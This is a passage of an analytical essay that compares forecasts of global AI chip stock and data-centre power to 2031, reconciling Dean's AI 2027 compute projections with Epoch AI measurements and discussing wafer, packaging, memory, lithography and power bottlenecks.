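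A logistic curve that starts at 30 GW, grows 2.2x in its first year, and later rises from 300 GW to 373 GW in a single year would level off at roughly 450 GW. The published argument doesn't explain why the world should stop there. This may not matter for a forecast that ends in 2031, but it is a reason not to extend the curve much further.

Europe 2031 also checks its total of 373 GW against the supply of lithography machines. It assumes that there will be about 700 of the most advanced machines by 2031, which could in theory make enough chips for 780 to 870 GW of AI compute from 2026 onwards. It also assumes that half their capacity goes to AI chips, which gives 390 to 430 GW. About 30 GW of the 373 GW already existed, so the machines would have to supply only about 340 GW, plus replacements for retired chips. This leaves somewhat more room than a comparison with the full 373 GW suggests.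 If only 40% of capacity went to AI chips, the machines could supply about 310 to 350 GW, and the forecast would be close to the limit.

Europe 2031 and Dean both give a growth rate of 1.25x, but for different quantities. Dean's rate is for the area of chips made each year, and additions measured in H100e would grow faster. The rate in Europe 2031 is for total gigawatts, including capacity already installed.

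The AI Futures Project released its next scenario on 9 July 2026 under another name, *AI 2040*. The announcement describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The growth of AI compute in such a world would depend partly on what governments allowed, so a projection of it could not simply replace the 2025 forecast. The main posts on the group's blog between December 2025 and October 2026 are about timelines, regulation and the grading of earlier predictions. One from June 2026, co-written by Dean, forecasts Chinese progress in lithography. The 300 GW figure is therefore second-hand, from a draft that described work the group had not yet published.

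### Forecasts with other methods

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing about 4x a year until 2030. It estimated the largest training run that power, chip manufacturing, data and the unavoidable delays inside a large computation would each allow. For chips, it projected that 100 million H100e could be available for training, with a range from 20 million to 400 million. Running at 8-bit precision and 40% of their rated speed, 100 million H100e would complete a run of 9×10^29 operations in a little over four months.

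Epoch AI's 100 million H100e imply a much larger world stock than Dean's 100 million, because they are only the chips available for a single training run. Epoch AI assumed that, after allowing for competing developers and the chips that serve users, a company could gather 10% to 40% of the existing supply for a run. The world stock would then be 250 million to 1 billion H100e. Starting from Dean's estimate of 4 million at the end of 2023, the stock would have to grow 1.8x to 2.2x a year to reach that range by the end of 2030. Dean's growth rate of 2.25x a year is slightly higher.

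The study's main conclusion was more modest because Epoch AI expected power to run short before chips. It concluded that training runs of 2×10^29 operations would probably be possible by 2030. Epoch AI projected that capacity at all American data centres would grow 15% a year, from 40 GW to about 90 GW in 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. AI had 3 GW at the end of 2023, so its capacity would grow about 1.5x a year.

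Such an estimate is sensitive to small changes in its inputs because it subtracts one large number from another. If total capacity grew 20% a year instead of 15%, it would reach nearly 120 GW, and AI's part would double to about 60 GW. Epoch AI considered growth of 10% to 30% a year achievable and called its figures conservative. Europe 2031 puts the whole world's AI capacity at 30 GW by the start of 2026, so Epoch AI's central estimate for American power now looks far too low.

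RAND, an American research institute, published *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (2025) a few months before Dean's forecast. It assumed that chip supply would keep growing exponentially and projected that AI data centres would need 68 GW worldwide by 2027. Dean's supply-side model, which works from factory capacity, gives 62 GW. The two forecasts therefore differ by only about a tenth in gigawatts, despite their different methods.

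In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency projects much slower growth, with electricity use at AI-focused data centres tripling between 2025 and 2030, or about 1.25x a year. The agency argues that bottlenecks have made more aggressive scenarios less likely in the near term, despite booming investment. Electricity use differs from capacity because data centres rarely draw their full rated power, but that difference could explain the gap between tripling and tenfold growth only if utilisation fell by more than half.

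The agency's capacity figures are also low. Its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, as reported in TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030*, counts about 120 GW of data centres of all kinds and forecasts another 120 GW before 2030. AI would take about 75% of the addition, or 90 GW. The revised AI Futures Project figure would require roughly 270 GW beyond what existed at the start of 2026. Some of the 2026 growth falls outside the agency's 90 GW, and the two groups may define an AI data centre differently. Even so, the agency expects the world to build far less capacity than the AI Futures Project's forecast would require.

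Metaculus' *What will be the total AI compute capacity on January 1, 2028?* (2025) asks forecasters for estimates for Dean's final date. The question opened on 1 September 2025 and accepts forecasts until the end of 2027, but in October 2025 it had no forecasters and therefore no median. The answer range runs from below 15 million to above 200 million, evidently in H100e, and Dean's 100 million falls well inside it. The question's writers chose the range to cover the outcomes they thought worth distinguishing, so it is not evidence of what forecasters expect.

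The table below shows the average annual growth that each forecast implies. For Epoch AI's chip forecast, growth is measured from Dean's estimate of 4 million H100e at the end of 2023, and for RAND's forecast, from Dean's estimate of 9 GW at the end of 2024. The 2026 forecasts have ranges because "by 2030" or "by 2031" could mean the start or the end of the year.

| Forecast | Date | Quantity | Value and unit | Horizon | Implied growth |
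|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2024 | Chips available for training | 100 million H100e (20–400 million) | 2030 | 1.8–2.2x for the stock |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | US power capacity for AI | 30 GW | 2030 | 1.5x |
| RAND | January 2025 | Power needed by AI data centres | 68 GW | 2027 | About 2x |
| Dean | April 2025 | Stock | 100 million H100e | December 2027 | 2.25x stated, 2.31x needed |
| Dean | April 2025 | Power for the stock | 62 GW | End of 2027 | 1.9x |
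| AI Futures Project spreadsheet, reported by Europe 2031 | 2025 | Power for the stock | 435 GW | 2030 | 1.9x from 2027 |
| Metaculus | September 2025 | Total AI compute capacity | No median in October 2025 | 1 January 2028 | – |
| AI Futures Project revision, reported in the Europe 2031 draft | May 2026 | Power for the stock | 300 GW | 2030 | 1.6–1.8x |
| Europe 2031 | June 2026 | Power for the stock | About 370 GW | 2031 | 1.5–1.7x, falling to 1.25x |
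| IEA | After its 2025 report | Electricity use at AI-focused data centres | Three times the 2025 level | 2030 | 1.25x |

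## How much of the gap remains when like is compared with like?

Dean's forecast starts from 10 million H100e in March 2025. If that stock compounds for the 33 months to December 2027, it reaches 93 million at his rate of 2.25x a year, 124 million at 2.5x and 267 million at 3.3x. Compared with the 3.3x trend, the forecast looks too low by a factor of almost three. Even the lower end of Epoch AI's interval around the trend (2.7x) gives 154 million, which is still well above the forecast, and the upper end (4.1x) gives about 480 million.

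Most of this difference disappears when the growth figures and the forecasts cover the same years and count the same thing. Some of the gap remains, and correcting the levels widens it.

### The surge of 2023

The biggest mismatch is in the years covered. The 3.3x rate includes 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold, while Dean was forecasting growth after that surge. Epoch AI's rate for the period since 2024 is 2.5x. Using it lowers the projection for December 2027 from 267 million to 124 million, which removes 143 million of the 174 million difference, or 82%. Measured in logarithms, the natural scale for compound growth, the share is 73%.

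Dean's estimate of 2023 production was also higher than Epoch AI's. He put it at 2 million H100e, including 0.8 million from makers other than Nvidia, mostly Google. The medians in Epoch's table total only 1.29 million for Nvidia and Google together. The two sources are close for 2024, at 5 million for Dean and 5.3 million for Epoch. Production therefore grew 2.5x in 2024 on Dean's figures and 4.1x on Epoch's. Epoch's growth rate falls to 3.1x if only Nvidia and Google are counted in both years.

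Dean predicted a mild slowdown, with production growing 2.5x in 2024 and 2.2x in 2025. If we start from Epoch's 4.1x instead of his 2.5x, growth falls by almost half in a year. Part of the apparent disagreement about the future is therefore a disagreement about how many TPUs Google received in 2023.

### Additions against additions

Dean's 2.25x is a growth rate for the stock, whereas Epoch's 2.5x is for additions. Dean's table also gives yearly production, which can be compared with Epoch's figure. Production grows 2.2x in 2025, 2.3x in 2026 and 2.4x in 2027, or 2.29x a year on average. Without the 5 million H100e that depend on the scenario's account of 2027, the average would be 2.22x.

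The two growth rates are now 2.29x and 2.5x a year, or about 23% and 26% a quarter. That difference is too small to see amid the large quarterly swings of 2024 and 2025.

A small difference in growth rates still compounds. If production grew 2.5x a year from Dean's 5 million in 2024, the chips made from 2024 to 2027 would total 127 million H100e, compared with 101 million on his own figures. The cruder calculation, which applied 2.5x directly to the stock, gave 124 million, so confusing stock with additions changes the total little here.

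Confusing the stock with additions matters more for measured growth in 2025. Dean's forecast for the year was too low on both measures, but it missed by more on the stock (a forecast of 2.1x against Epoch AI's 3x) than on additions (2.2x against 2.7x).

### Where the stock actually stood

A forecast with slow growth can still be accurate if it starts from a high enough base. Dean's base looks high, at 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024 compared with Epoch's running total of 6.9 million. Starting 24% higher would offset the difference between annual growth of 2.25x and 2.5x for two years, but it would offset the difference between 2.25x and 3.3x for less than seven months.

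Sales overtook Dean's forecast within about half a year. Epoch's quarterly figures imply that chip designers added about 2.7 million H100e in the first quarter of 2025, which brings the running total to 9.6 million at the end of March, when Dean's forecast begins at 10 million. By the end of September, designers had sold about 16 million, compared with 15 million on a steady path between Dean's figures for March and December. By the end of the year, they had sold 20 million, compared with his forecast of 18 million.

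The head start in Dean's total is probably not real, because the two totals include different old chips. Dean's contains about 2 million H100e from before 2023, while Epoch's contains only 0.28 million from 2022 and nothing earlier. Replacing Epoch's older chips with Dean's gives 8.6 million at the end of 2024, almost exactly his figure, and about 22 million at the end of 2025, a fifth more than he forecast. It also lowers measured growth of the stock in 2025 from 3x to about 2.5x. Since the 2 million was an assumption, the close match at the end of 2024 may be partly luck. Still, his starting level seems fine, and his error was to expect sales of 11 million H100e in 2025, when designers sold about 14 million.

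Someone could object that chips in boxes don't count, and that the 12 to 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 fell short of Dean's 18 million. But he adds each year's whole production to the stock by December, with no allowance for installation, and he starts from estimates of shipments. Sales are the right comparison for his number. A long installation delay also looks less likely than it once did. Epoch AI notes that CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and had cut it to weeks by late that year. (Nvidia may book a sale before the cloud company receives the chips, though, which would lengthen the delay again.)

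Dean's errors for individual owners were larger than his error for the total. Adding the purchases he expected in 2025 to his estimates of earlier holdings gives Google about 4 million H100e, Meta 2.7 million and xAI 1.5 million. Epoch estimates about 5 million for Google and 2.3 million for Meta, before any allowance for installation. It estimates that xAI was using 0.6 to 0.7 million. The combined figures for the three companies are close, at 8.2 million from Dean and about 8 million from Epoch, because Google's excess over Dean's figure made up for xAI's shortfall. The chips that Dean missed in 2025 must therefore have gone mostly to other buyers.

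According to Epoch AI, computing capacity grew 2.6x in the year to the second quarter of 2026. If that applies to the running total, which was about 12.5 million H100e in mid-2025, the world had roughly 32 million by mid-2026. If Dean's forecast rises steadily between his figures for the end of 2025 and the end of 2026, it reaches 27 million in mid-2026. On this rough comparison, measured sales were about a fifth above his forecast, up from a tenth at the end of 2025.

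His next year-end figure, 40 million, now looks very likely to be too low. For the total to stay below it, designers would have to sell less than 8 million H100e in the second half of 2026, less than they sold in the second half of 2025. If additions grow 2.5x over the whole year, the total will reach about 55 million. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the stock to grow about as fast as in 2025, when it tripled. That would bring it to about 60 million, although a footnote gave a range of 2x to 3x for growth.

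### Why 10, 15 and 30 gigawatts can describe the same moment

Dean forecast that AI data centres would need 15 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's January 2026 total was just over 10 GW, while Europe 2031 put capacity at about 30 GW. The forecast therefore appears about 50% too high compared with Epoch AI's total, but about 50% too low compared with Europe 2031's figure.

The 10 GW covers only the chips. Epoch AI suggests doubling it to allow for the rest of each facility, which gives 20 GW. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the chips total just over 15 million H100e, so a whole facility needs about 1.3 kilowatts per H100e.

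The date explains some of the remaining gap. Chip designers had sold close to 15 million H100e by the end of September 2025 and 20 million three months later. At 1.3 kilowatts each, the 20 million would need about 27 GW. That is probably a little high, since the newest chips use less power for the same computing. OpenAI has a reported 1.9 GW and an estimated 1.7 million H100e, or 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, the world's 20 million would need 22 GW. This is a plausible lower figure but not an independent check, because Epoch derived OpenAI's chip count from its power capacity.

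So the chips sold by the end of 2025 needed roughly 22 to 27 GW. Including designers that Epoch doesn't track, which could add up to 10%, and some chips from before 2022 brings the upper end to about 30 GW. Europe 2031's figure may also include buildings that have power but no chips yet. Epoch AI's July 2026 overview of AI energy use gives a consistent but imprecise figure of "tens of gigawatts globally".

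Dean's forecast of 15 GW is out of line with the others. Like Europe 2031's figure, it covers whole facilities, but it allows only about 830 watts for each of his 18 million H100e. At 1.1 to 1.3 kilowatts each, they would have required 20 to 24 GW. He expected power per H100e to fall quickly as new chips arrived, but the average across all chips in use seems to have fallen more slowly. Testing his forecast in gigawatts would therefore mix an error about chips with a larger error about electricity. The same applies to his forecast of 62 GW for 2027.

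### Missing chips and retired chips

Epoch's total includes some weak chips that Dean leaves out. He counts only chips with a total processing performance of at least 4,000 and a performance density (that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) of at least 4, which is just below the level of Nvidia's A100.

Amazon's older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips are an example. You et al. describe them as about a quarter as powerful as the Trainium2, or roughly a sixth of an H100, and estimate that Amazon deployed between 500,000 and 1 million of them in 2024. That is at most 165,000 H100e, or about 2% of the running total at the end of that year. Some of Google's smaller TPUs may also fall below the floor.

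The designers missing from Epoch's data have a larger effect, in the opposite direction. Dean scaled up from Nvidia's estimated market share, so in principle his total includes all designers. If the missing chips make up close to 10% of the world's stock, the true total at the end of 2025 was nearer 22 million H100e, even before counting older chips, and Dean's forecast would look even lower by comparison.

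Retiring old chips would reduce the measured stock very little by the end of 2027. With Dean's four-year chip life, all chips sold before 2024 would be retired by then. In Epoch's series, these total 1.6 million H100e, about 1% of the stock at the end of 2027 if additions kept growing 2.5x a year. With a three-year life, chips sold in 2024 would also be retired, and the total loss would be about 5%.

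### How the forecasters graded themselves

The AI Futures Project has compared AI 2027 with events twice. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) gives each quantitative prediction a pace. A pace of 1x means that reality is moving as fast as the scenario, and 0.5x means half as fast, so a prediction that comes true late scores below 1x. For example, OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 rather than June, and the group counts that prediction as well behind.

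The group judges that compute growth was "mostly on pace" in 2025, with the possible exception of the largest training run. The world's stock would come out slightly ahead of pace by the same method. Dean's path from 10 million H100e in March 2025 reaches 20 million after about ten and a half months, and actual sales got there in nine, nearly 1.2 times as fast.

Seven of the fifteen predictions the group graded are about compute, probably because the scenario gives more numbers for compute than for most other things. A plain average of all fifteen would largely reflect compute, which the group considers less central than other measures of AI progress. The group is less sure how capable an AI system a given amount of compute will produce. It therefore averages within each category first and then across categories, which gives an overall pace of 58% to 66%. The individual predictions have a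 mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The higher figure is consistent with the compute predictions having done better than the others. If the seven compute predictions averaged exactly 1x, the other eight would have to average about 0.53x to produce 75%. The group's headline figure of "roughly 65%" is the wrong number for judging its compute forecast.

Estimates for OpenAI, on which Dean modeled the leading company, support the grade. His table of training runs gives the leading company 9% of a world stock of 18 million H100e from July 2025 to February 2026, or about 1.6 million H100e. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Dean projected that the leading company would spend $16 billion on compute in 2025, and press reports say OpenAI spent the same amount on cloud services. He projected $40 billion for 2026, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that OpenAI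 would spend $50 billion.

Dean's forecast for the training run seems to have been too high. He expected a run of 4×10^27 operations, eight times the size of the largest known run, to finish by February 2026. The group's best guess in early 2026 was that no company had yet trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, though it stressed that it was very uncertain. OpenAI seems to have had the chips that Dean expected, so the error concerns how companies used their compute and is weak evidence about how much the world had.

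The second grading, in the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), is less useful here because the text gives no separate score for compute. It raised the overall pace from 65% to between 70% and 90%. However, the group had removed the compute predictions for late 2025 from the evaluation, and it left out the compute budget of the scenario's leading Chinese company because it had too little data. The increase therefore isn't evidence that compute sped up. The group still considered 12% of the world's compute a reasonable estimate for China as a whole, not far from the 10% that Epoch derives from customs records.

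### What remains

The corrections can be put in order by asking what the stock would be at the end of 2027 if the measured trend continued.

| Basis of the projection | Stock at end of 2027 (million H100e) | Relative to Dean's 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3x a year, applied to Dean's stock of March 2025 | 267 | 2.7 |
| 2.5x a year, the rate since 2024 | 124 | 1.2 |
| 2.5x a year, applied to additions from Dean's 2024 production | 127 | 1.3 |
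| 2.5x a year, applied to measured additions in 2025 | 142 | 1.4 |
| The same, less chips more than four years old | 141 | 1.4 |

A gap of about 40% remains, or more if the missing designers are large. Most of it arises because additions in 2025 were larger than Dean expected. If additions grew from their actual 2025 level at his rates for 2026 and 2027, the stock would reach 128 million. The larger additions in 2025 therefore account for 28 million of the excess, and the assumption of 2.5x growth afterwards accounts for the other 14 million.

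The extra computing power in 2025 probably came from more silicon rather than better silicon. Dean expected the average chip made that year to have 1.22 times the H100's computing power per unit of area. By his figures, Nvidia's B200 has 2.5 times the H100's performance on twice the area, a ratio of 1.25, and the Hopper chips Nvidia was still selling have a ratio of about 1. Nvidia makes most of the total, so the average can't have been much better than he assumed. The total chip area produced must therefore have roughly doubled, whereas he had forecast growth of 1.65x. Without his reduction for manufacturing difficulty, Dean's method would have given growth of 2.7x (2 times 1.35), the same as Epoch measured for 2025. One year is weak evidence that the reduction was a mistake, and chips from Google or Amazon could have shifted the average.

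| Quantity | Dean's forecast or estimate | Latest measured value |
|---|---|---|
| Additions in 2024 | 5 million H100e | 5.3 million |
| Stock, end of 2024 | 8.5 million H100e | 6.9 million, or 8.6 million with Dean's older chips |
| Stock, March 2025 | 10 million H100e | About 9.6 million |
| Additions in 2025 | 11 million H100e | About 14 million |
| Stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | About 20 million sold, 12–16 million running |
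| Stock, mid-2026 | 27 million H100e (interpolated) | About 32 million (implied) |
| Growth of additions, 2025 | 2.2x | 2.7x |
| Growth of additions, longer run | 2.29x a year, 2024–2027 | 2.5x a year since 2024 |
| Facility power, end of 2025 | 15 GW | About 22–27 GW (implied) |
| Leading company's compute, around end of 2025 | 1.6 million H100e | 1.7 million (OpenAI) |
| Largest training run by February 2026 | 4×10^27 operations | 5×10^26 (largest known) |
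| Spending on AI data centres, 2026 | $600 billion | Approaching $1 trillion a year |

The difference in the spending row may partly explain why production beat the forecast. Epoch AI expected AI capital expenditure to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, while Dean's forecast didn't reach that sum until 2027. The definitions may not match exactly, but buyers were evidently willing to pay for more chips, and sooner, than Dean assumed. Higher spending doesn't explain how packaging and memory makers managed to meet the extra demand.

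It is also unclear whether additions will keep growing faster than Dean forecast. The difference between 2.29x and 2.5x is small enough to be noise. Because additions were high in 2025, they can also grow much more slowly from here and still bring the stock to the 100 million he forecast. Growth of about 1.9x a year in 2026 and 2027 would be enough, as would 2.5x in 2026 followed by 1.3x in 2027.

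## Why do forecasters expect growth to slow?

The main argument for a slowdown is that AI chips can't keep taking a larger share of chip production indefinitely. Their output could grow much faster than the chip industry because they started as a tiny part of it. A factory that makes fewer phone processors and more AI chips can double its AI output without adding machines, but it can't keep doing this once AI chips make up most of its output.

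### Taking capacity from other products

The table starts from Dean's estimate that AI used at most 3% of the capacity of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023, and shows how that share would change if AI's wafer use doubled every year.

| Year | AI's share if capacity is fixed | AI's share if capacity grows 15% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3% | 3% |
| 2024 | 6% | 5% |
| 2025 | 12% | 9% |
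| 2026 | 24% | 16% |
| 2027 | 48% | 27% |
| 2028 | 96% | 48% |
| 2029 | – | 83% |

After four doublings, AI would use 48% of wafer capacity if capacity stayed fixed, or 27% if it grew by 15% a year. That expansion delays the point at which AI uses all the capacity by little more than a year. After that, AI's use of wafers can grow only as fast as capacity does, so its growth falls from 2x to 1.15x a year.

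By this arithmetic, growth could stay at 2x until the year the capacity runs out and then slow suddenly, with no sign of the slowdown in earlier sales data. In practice, growth would probably slow earlier, because the last phone and PC makers to give up their wafers will be those willing to pay the most for them.

AI already takes a large share of one of those lines, N3, the TSMC manufacturing generation to which nearly all the main AI chips are moving. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that AI will take just under 60% of N3 wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These figures aren't directly comparable with Dean's 3%, because they cover a single generation and include the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers. Some of the rise comes from phone makers moving to the newer N2 generation. Still, once AI has 86%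 of N3, taking the rest would give it only 16% more N3 wafers.

The phone makers' remaining allocation isn't very large either. Chiam and colleagues estimate it at 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026, a quarter of which could make about 1.5 million of Google's TPUv7 chips. Those chips would provide 3.5 million H100e, a tenth of what the world would add in 2026 if additions grew 2.5x. Switching the whole allocation to AI chips would provide only about 14 million H100e, and it could be done only once.

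### Advanced packaging

TSMC expects its capacity for CoWoS, its advanced packaging, to grow more than 80% a year (1.8x) from 2022 to 2027, according to index.vn's *TSMC raises global chip market forecast to $1.5 trillion*. That is faster than the 1.65x a year in Dean's forecast. Combined with Dean's 1.35x a year for better chips, it would allow additions to grow about 2.4x a year, close to the measured rate.

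Analysts disagree about whether packaging is still the tightest limit. Creative Strategies' *The Reordering To AI/HPC* calls it the binding constraint, and TweakTown's *TSMC can't keep up with AI chip demand* also describes it as tighter than wafer supply. Chiam and colleagues judged in March 2026 that it was easing. They say TSMC sizes its packaging lines to the wafers it expects to have, since extra capacity would be useless without chips to package. If so, packaging lines would look almost full in any year, even if something else were limiting production.

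Packaging is also the easiest step to move elsewhere. Nvidia used the packaging company Amkor for H200 chips bound for China, and Google and Amazon have begun to use an Intel process for some of their chips. But other products are starting to need advanced packaging too. Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* reports a forecast that one line of AMD server processors will use about 50,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026 and 270,000 in 2027. In the same forecast, Nvidia's use grows 57%, to 1.2 million wafers. The numbers are unofficial, but they show that AI chips can lose capacity to other products as well as gain it, even when those products go into the same data centres.

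### High-bandwidth memory

Memory makers produce HBM on the same kind of wafers as DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones, PCs and servers. HBM needs about three times as many wafers per bit as DRAM, and Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with the generation that arrives in 2026. Making more HBM therefore removes several times as much ordinary memory from the market.

Their figures also allow a rough estimate of how much further HBM production can grow. They estimate that a 25% fall in sales of consumer devices would free memory equal to 7% of all DRAM demand, or nearly 80% of HBM demand. This implies that HBM is about 9% of DRAM measured in bits. At three to four times as many wafers per bit as other DRAM, HBM would take 22% to 28% of DRAM wafers, so two more doublings of HBM production would use nearly all of them.

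If memory makers used the freed wafers to make HBM, the 80% would also shrink to an increase of only 20% to 27% in HBM output. SemiAnalysis expected consumer shipments to fall by 10% to 15%, and thought memory makers had already planned for that.

Each new AI chip also carries more high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Nvidia's Rubin has 50% more than the original Blackwell, and its successor, Rubin Ultra, will have roughly four times as much as Rubin. If the supply of HBM grew 1.6x in a year while memory per chip rose 50%, designers could make only 7% more chips. Computing power would grow by more than 7% because each chip would do more work, but designers would have to use much of the extra HBM to give each chip more memory.

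In 2026, ordinary memory became so expensive that it earned manufacturers as much as HBM or more, so they lost their incentive to ease the HBM shortage by switching wafers over. Chip designers can restore that incentive by paying more for HBM, probably when they negotiate prices for 2027. They seem willing to commit early. Micron, one of the three main suppliers, had contracts for more than 75% of its deliveries for fiscal 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*, and its management would not say when supply would catch up with demand.

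### Advanced wafers

TSMC can't quickly make more N3 wafers because it has run out of cleanroom, the dust-free factory space that chip machines need. Chiam and colleagues expect it to fall short of demand for two years from early 2026, even while running its lines above nominal capacity and moving some steps to other factories. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has said shortages will last until 2027, possibly longer. Creative Strategies' *The GPU Tsunami* puts demand for leading-edge wafers at 110% to 120% of supply, though its analysts call this a ballpark estimate.

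TSMC is in this position because it was careful. Its annual spending on factories and equipment did not exceed its previous peak until 2025, more than two years after the AI boom began. Creative Strategies estimates that a factory loses money when it runs below 75% to 80% of capacity, so a chipmaker that builds for demand that never comes can lose money for years. For 2026, TSMC committed $52 billion to $56 billion, most of it for advanced production.

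TSMC's stated plans allow faster growth than the 15% a year in the table above. The company projects that capacity for its 2-nanometre generation and the next one, A16, will grow 70% a year from 2026 to 2028. Part of that growth is normal for a new product line starting from a small base, and phone makers will use much of the capacity. But AI chip designers will be able to compete for it when they move on from N3, as they did for N3 capacity.

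According to index.vn, TSMC also projects that demand for AI accelerator wafers will have grown 11-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 1.82x a year. Multiplying that by 1.35 for better chips gives about 2.5x a year, the same as Epoch AI's measured growth of additions since 2024. The match is partly luck because the periods differ, but the number of wafers has evidently grown faster than the 1.65x a year that Dean assumed.

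New chip factories won't help before about 2030. Epoch AI estimates that upgrading an existing factory takes about two years and building a new one takes four or five, including permits and the time to reach good yields. Plants that TSMC decided on during the 2026 shortage would reach full output around 2030 or 2031. A slowdown caused by a wafer shortage in 2028 or 2029 could therefore be temporary, provided that TSMC still expects the demand when it has to pay for the new plants.

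### Lithography machines

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, argues in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that the supply of EUV machines will be the tightest limit on AI compute by 2030. Advanced factories need these machines to print leading-edge chips in volume. Data-centre builders can find other sites and generators, and chip designers can send packaging to another company, but only ASML makes EUV machines, and delivery takes 12 to 18 months.

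Europe 2031 used an estimate by Patel to calculate that about 700 machines could in theory support 780 to 870 GW. That averages 130 to 145 GW a year over the six years from 2026 to 2031, or 65 to 73 GW a year if half the capacity goes to AI.

The forecast adds 73 GW in 2031, its last year, rising from 300 GW to 373 GW. That is about as much as EUV machines could support in an average year at a half share. But ASML delivers the machines over time, so their output in 2031 should be well above the six-year average. On these figures, EUV could support larger additions that year than the forecast contains. Europe 2031 acknowledges that other bottlenecks might prevent them, but in that case EUV isn't the main cause of the slowdown.

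The weakest assumption is that AI gets half of the EUV machines' time. AI was already on course to use more than half of N3 capacity in 2026, although EUV machines also make other products. If AI got 70% of the machines' time, they could make chips for roughly 550 to 610 GW.

Manufacturers can also get more from each machine. TSMC's first version of N3 was costly, and the version that customers adopted widely uses far fewer EUV steps. This frees machine time for other wafers, though it can mean packing transistors less tightly. Better chip designs also increase the computing power added per watt. If computing per watt keeps improving 1.3x to 1.4x a year, a constant 73 GW of additions would still grow at that rate when measured in H100e.

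### Power

Forecasters disagree more about power than about any other limit. Patel doesn't expect it to hold back growth in the United States. In March 2026, he estimated that companies would add about 20 GW there that year. In October, *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) counted 60 GW under construction. Forty of the campuses alone had more than 24 GW due in 2027, and most of those were over half finished, with cooling and electrical equipment already in place. The paper suggested that the shortage could move from buildings to chips.

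The investor Brad Gerstner called SemiAnalysis's forecast of 43 GW of new capacity in 2027 too aggressive and guessed about 25 GW. (The title of SemiAnalysis's article gives 50 GW.) If additions of computing power grow 2.5x in both 2026 and 2027, the world will add about 89 million H100e in 2027. OpenAI's data centres used about 1.1 kilowatts per H100e at the end of 2025. If that falls by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 a year, the new chips will need 50 to 58 GW. SemiAnalysis's figures would be enough for most or all of them. Gerstner's would power only about 40 million H100e, barely more than the expected additions for 2026.

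The satellite counts fit SemiAnalysis's forecast best for 2027, but they don't show which forecast is right for 2028. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* reports that 58 GW of data centres of all kinds were under construction in the United States in November 2026, compared with 65 GW operating. Builders started 8.4 GW in the third quarter, down from a record 11.7 GW in the second, but October was the second-busiest month on record. If starts levelled off at around 10 GW a quarter, the capacity completed each year would stop growing a year or two later. After that, the computing power added each year could grow only through sites in other countries and better chips.

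Politics could reduce construction starts further. After the November elections, nine states had a governor or governor-elect who had imposed or promised a pause on data centres, and those states held 41% of planned American capacity. Most of the pledges affect projects that builders haven't started, so they could slow growth more in 2028 and later than in 2027.

### Demand and prices

A shortage gives suppliers a reason to expand, and there was plenty of evidence of a shortage in 2026. SemiAnalysis asked every small cloud company it knew for a modest cluster of chips and found that other customers had already reserved everything. On-demand rental prices were rising even for Hopper chips, which were nearly two generations old. Anthropic reduced its users' quotas at peak hours.

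Epoch AI tried to compare the growth of demand and supply. It estimated in May 2026 that the number of tokens the world's chips could produce, for a model of fixed size, was growing 3.4x a year. For demand, it used the number of tokens Google processes and an estimate for all providers, both of which had been growing about 10x a year. If those rates were right, the ratio of demand to supply would triple every year.

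Providers served those tokens, so the comparison is less alarming than it looks. The world's chips kept up with 10x growth, presumably through smaller models, more efficient software and the use of spare capacity. Epoch AI acknowledges that it doesn't know which models produced the tokens and that falling prices also encouraged use. Total traffic was about 5 billion tokens a second, input and output combined. Epoch AI estimates that the Blackwell chips alone could have handled that with a large model, unless the requests were very long.

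Long programming tasks provide better evidence for a coming shortage. Epoch AI calculated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. With requests 128,000 tokens long, the Blackwell chips could produce about 500 million. Actual demand could be lower, because not every employer will pay as much as Apple, which reportedly lets some engineers spend $300 a day.

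Suppliers have responded by raising their plans. Over about two years, TSMC raised its forecast for the whole chip market in 2030 from just over $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion, according to Capacity's *TSMC’s $1.5tn chip forecast signals decade of pressure* (2026). TSMC expects AI and other high-performance computing to make up 55% of that, or about $825 billion. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put capital expenditure at the largest cloud companies at $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up 11% from the previous quarter.

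Suppliers may be counting some of the demand for AI chips twice. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned in November 2026 that several chipmakers were planning around the same few buyers, including OpenAI. If they all build for the same orders, prices will fall and some will cut investment, which would slow the supply of chips a few years later.

### Lead times and cautious investors

Spending on AI chips has grown about 1.7x a year. SemiAnalysis puts it at $392 billion for 2026, and four more years at that pace would take it to about $3.3 trillion, a few per cent of the world's economic output. At that scale, even a buyer who is sure that AI will pay off has to persuade lenders to finance the purchase.

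Epoch AI argues that growth will slow before investors run out of money, because nobody knows what a thousandfold larger investment in compute would earn. Investors will therefore increase their spending in steps and look at the returns from each step before taking the next. Larger steps also take longer to complete.

| What a developer has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
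| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
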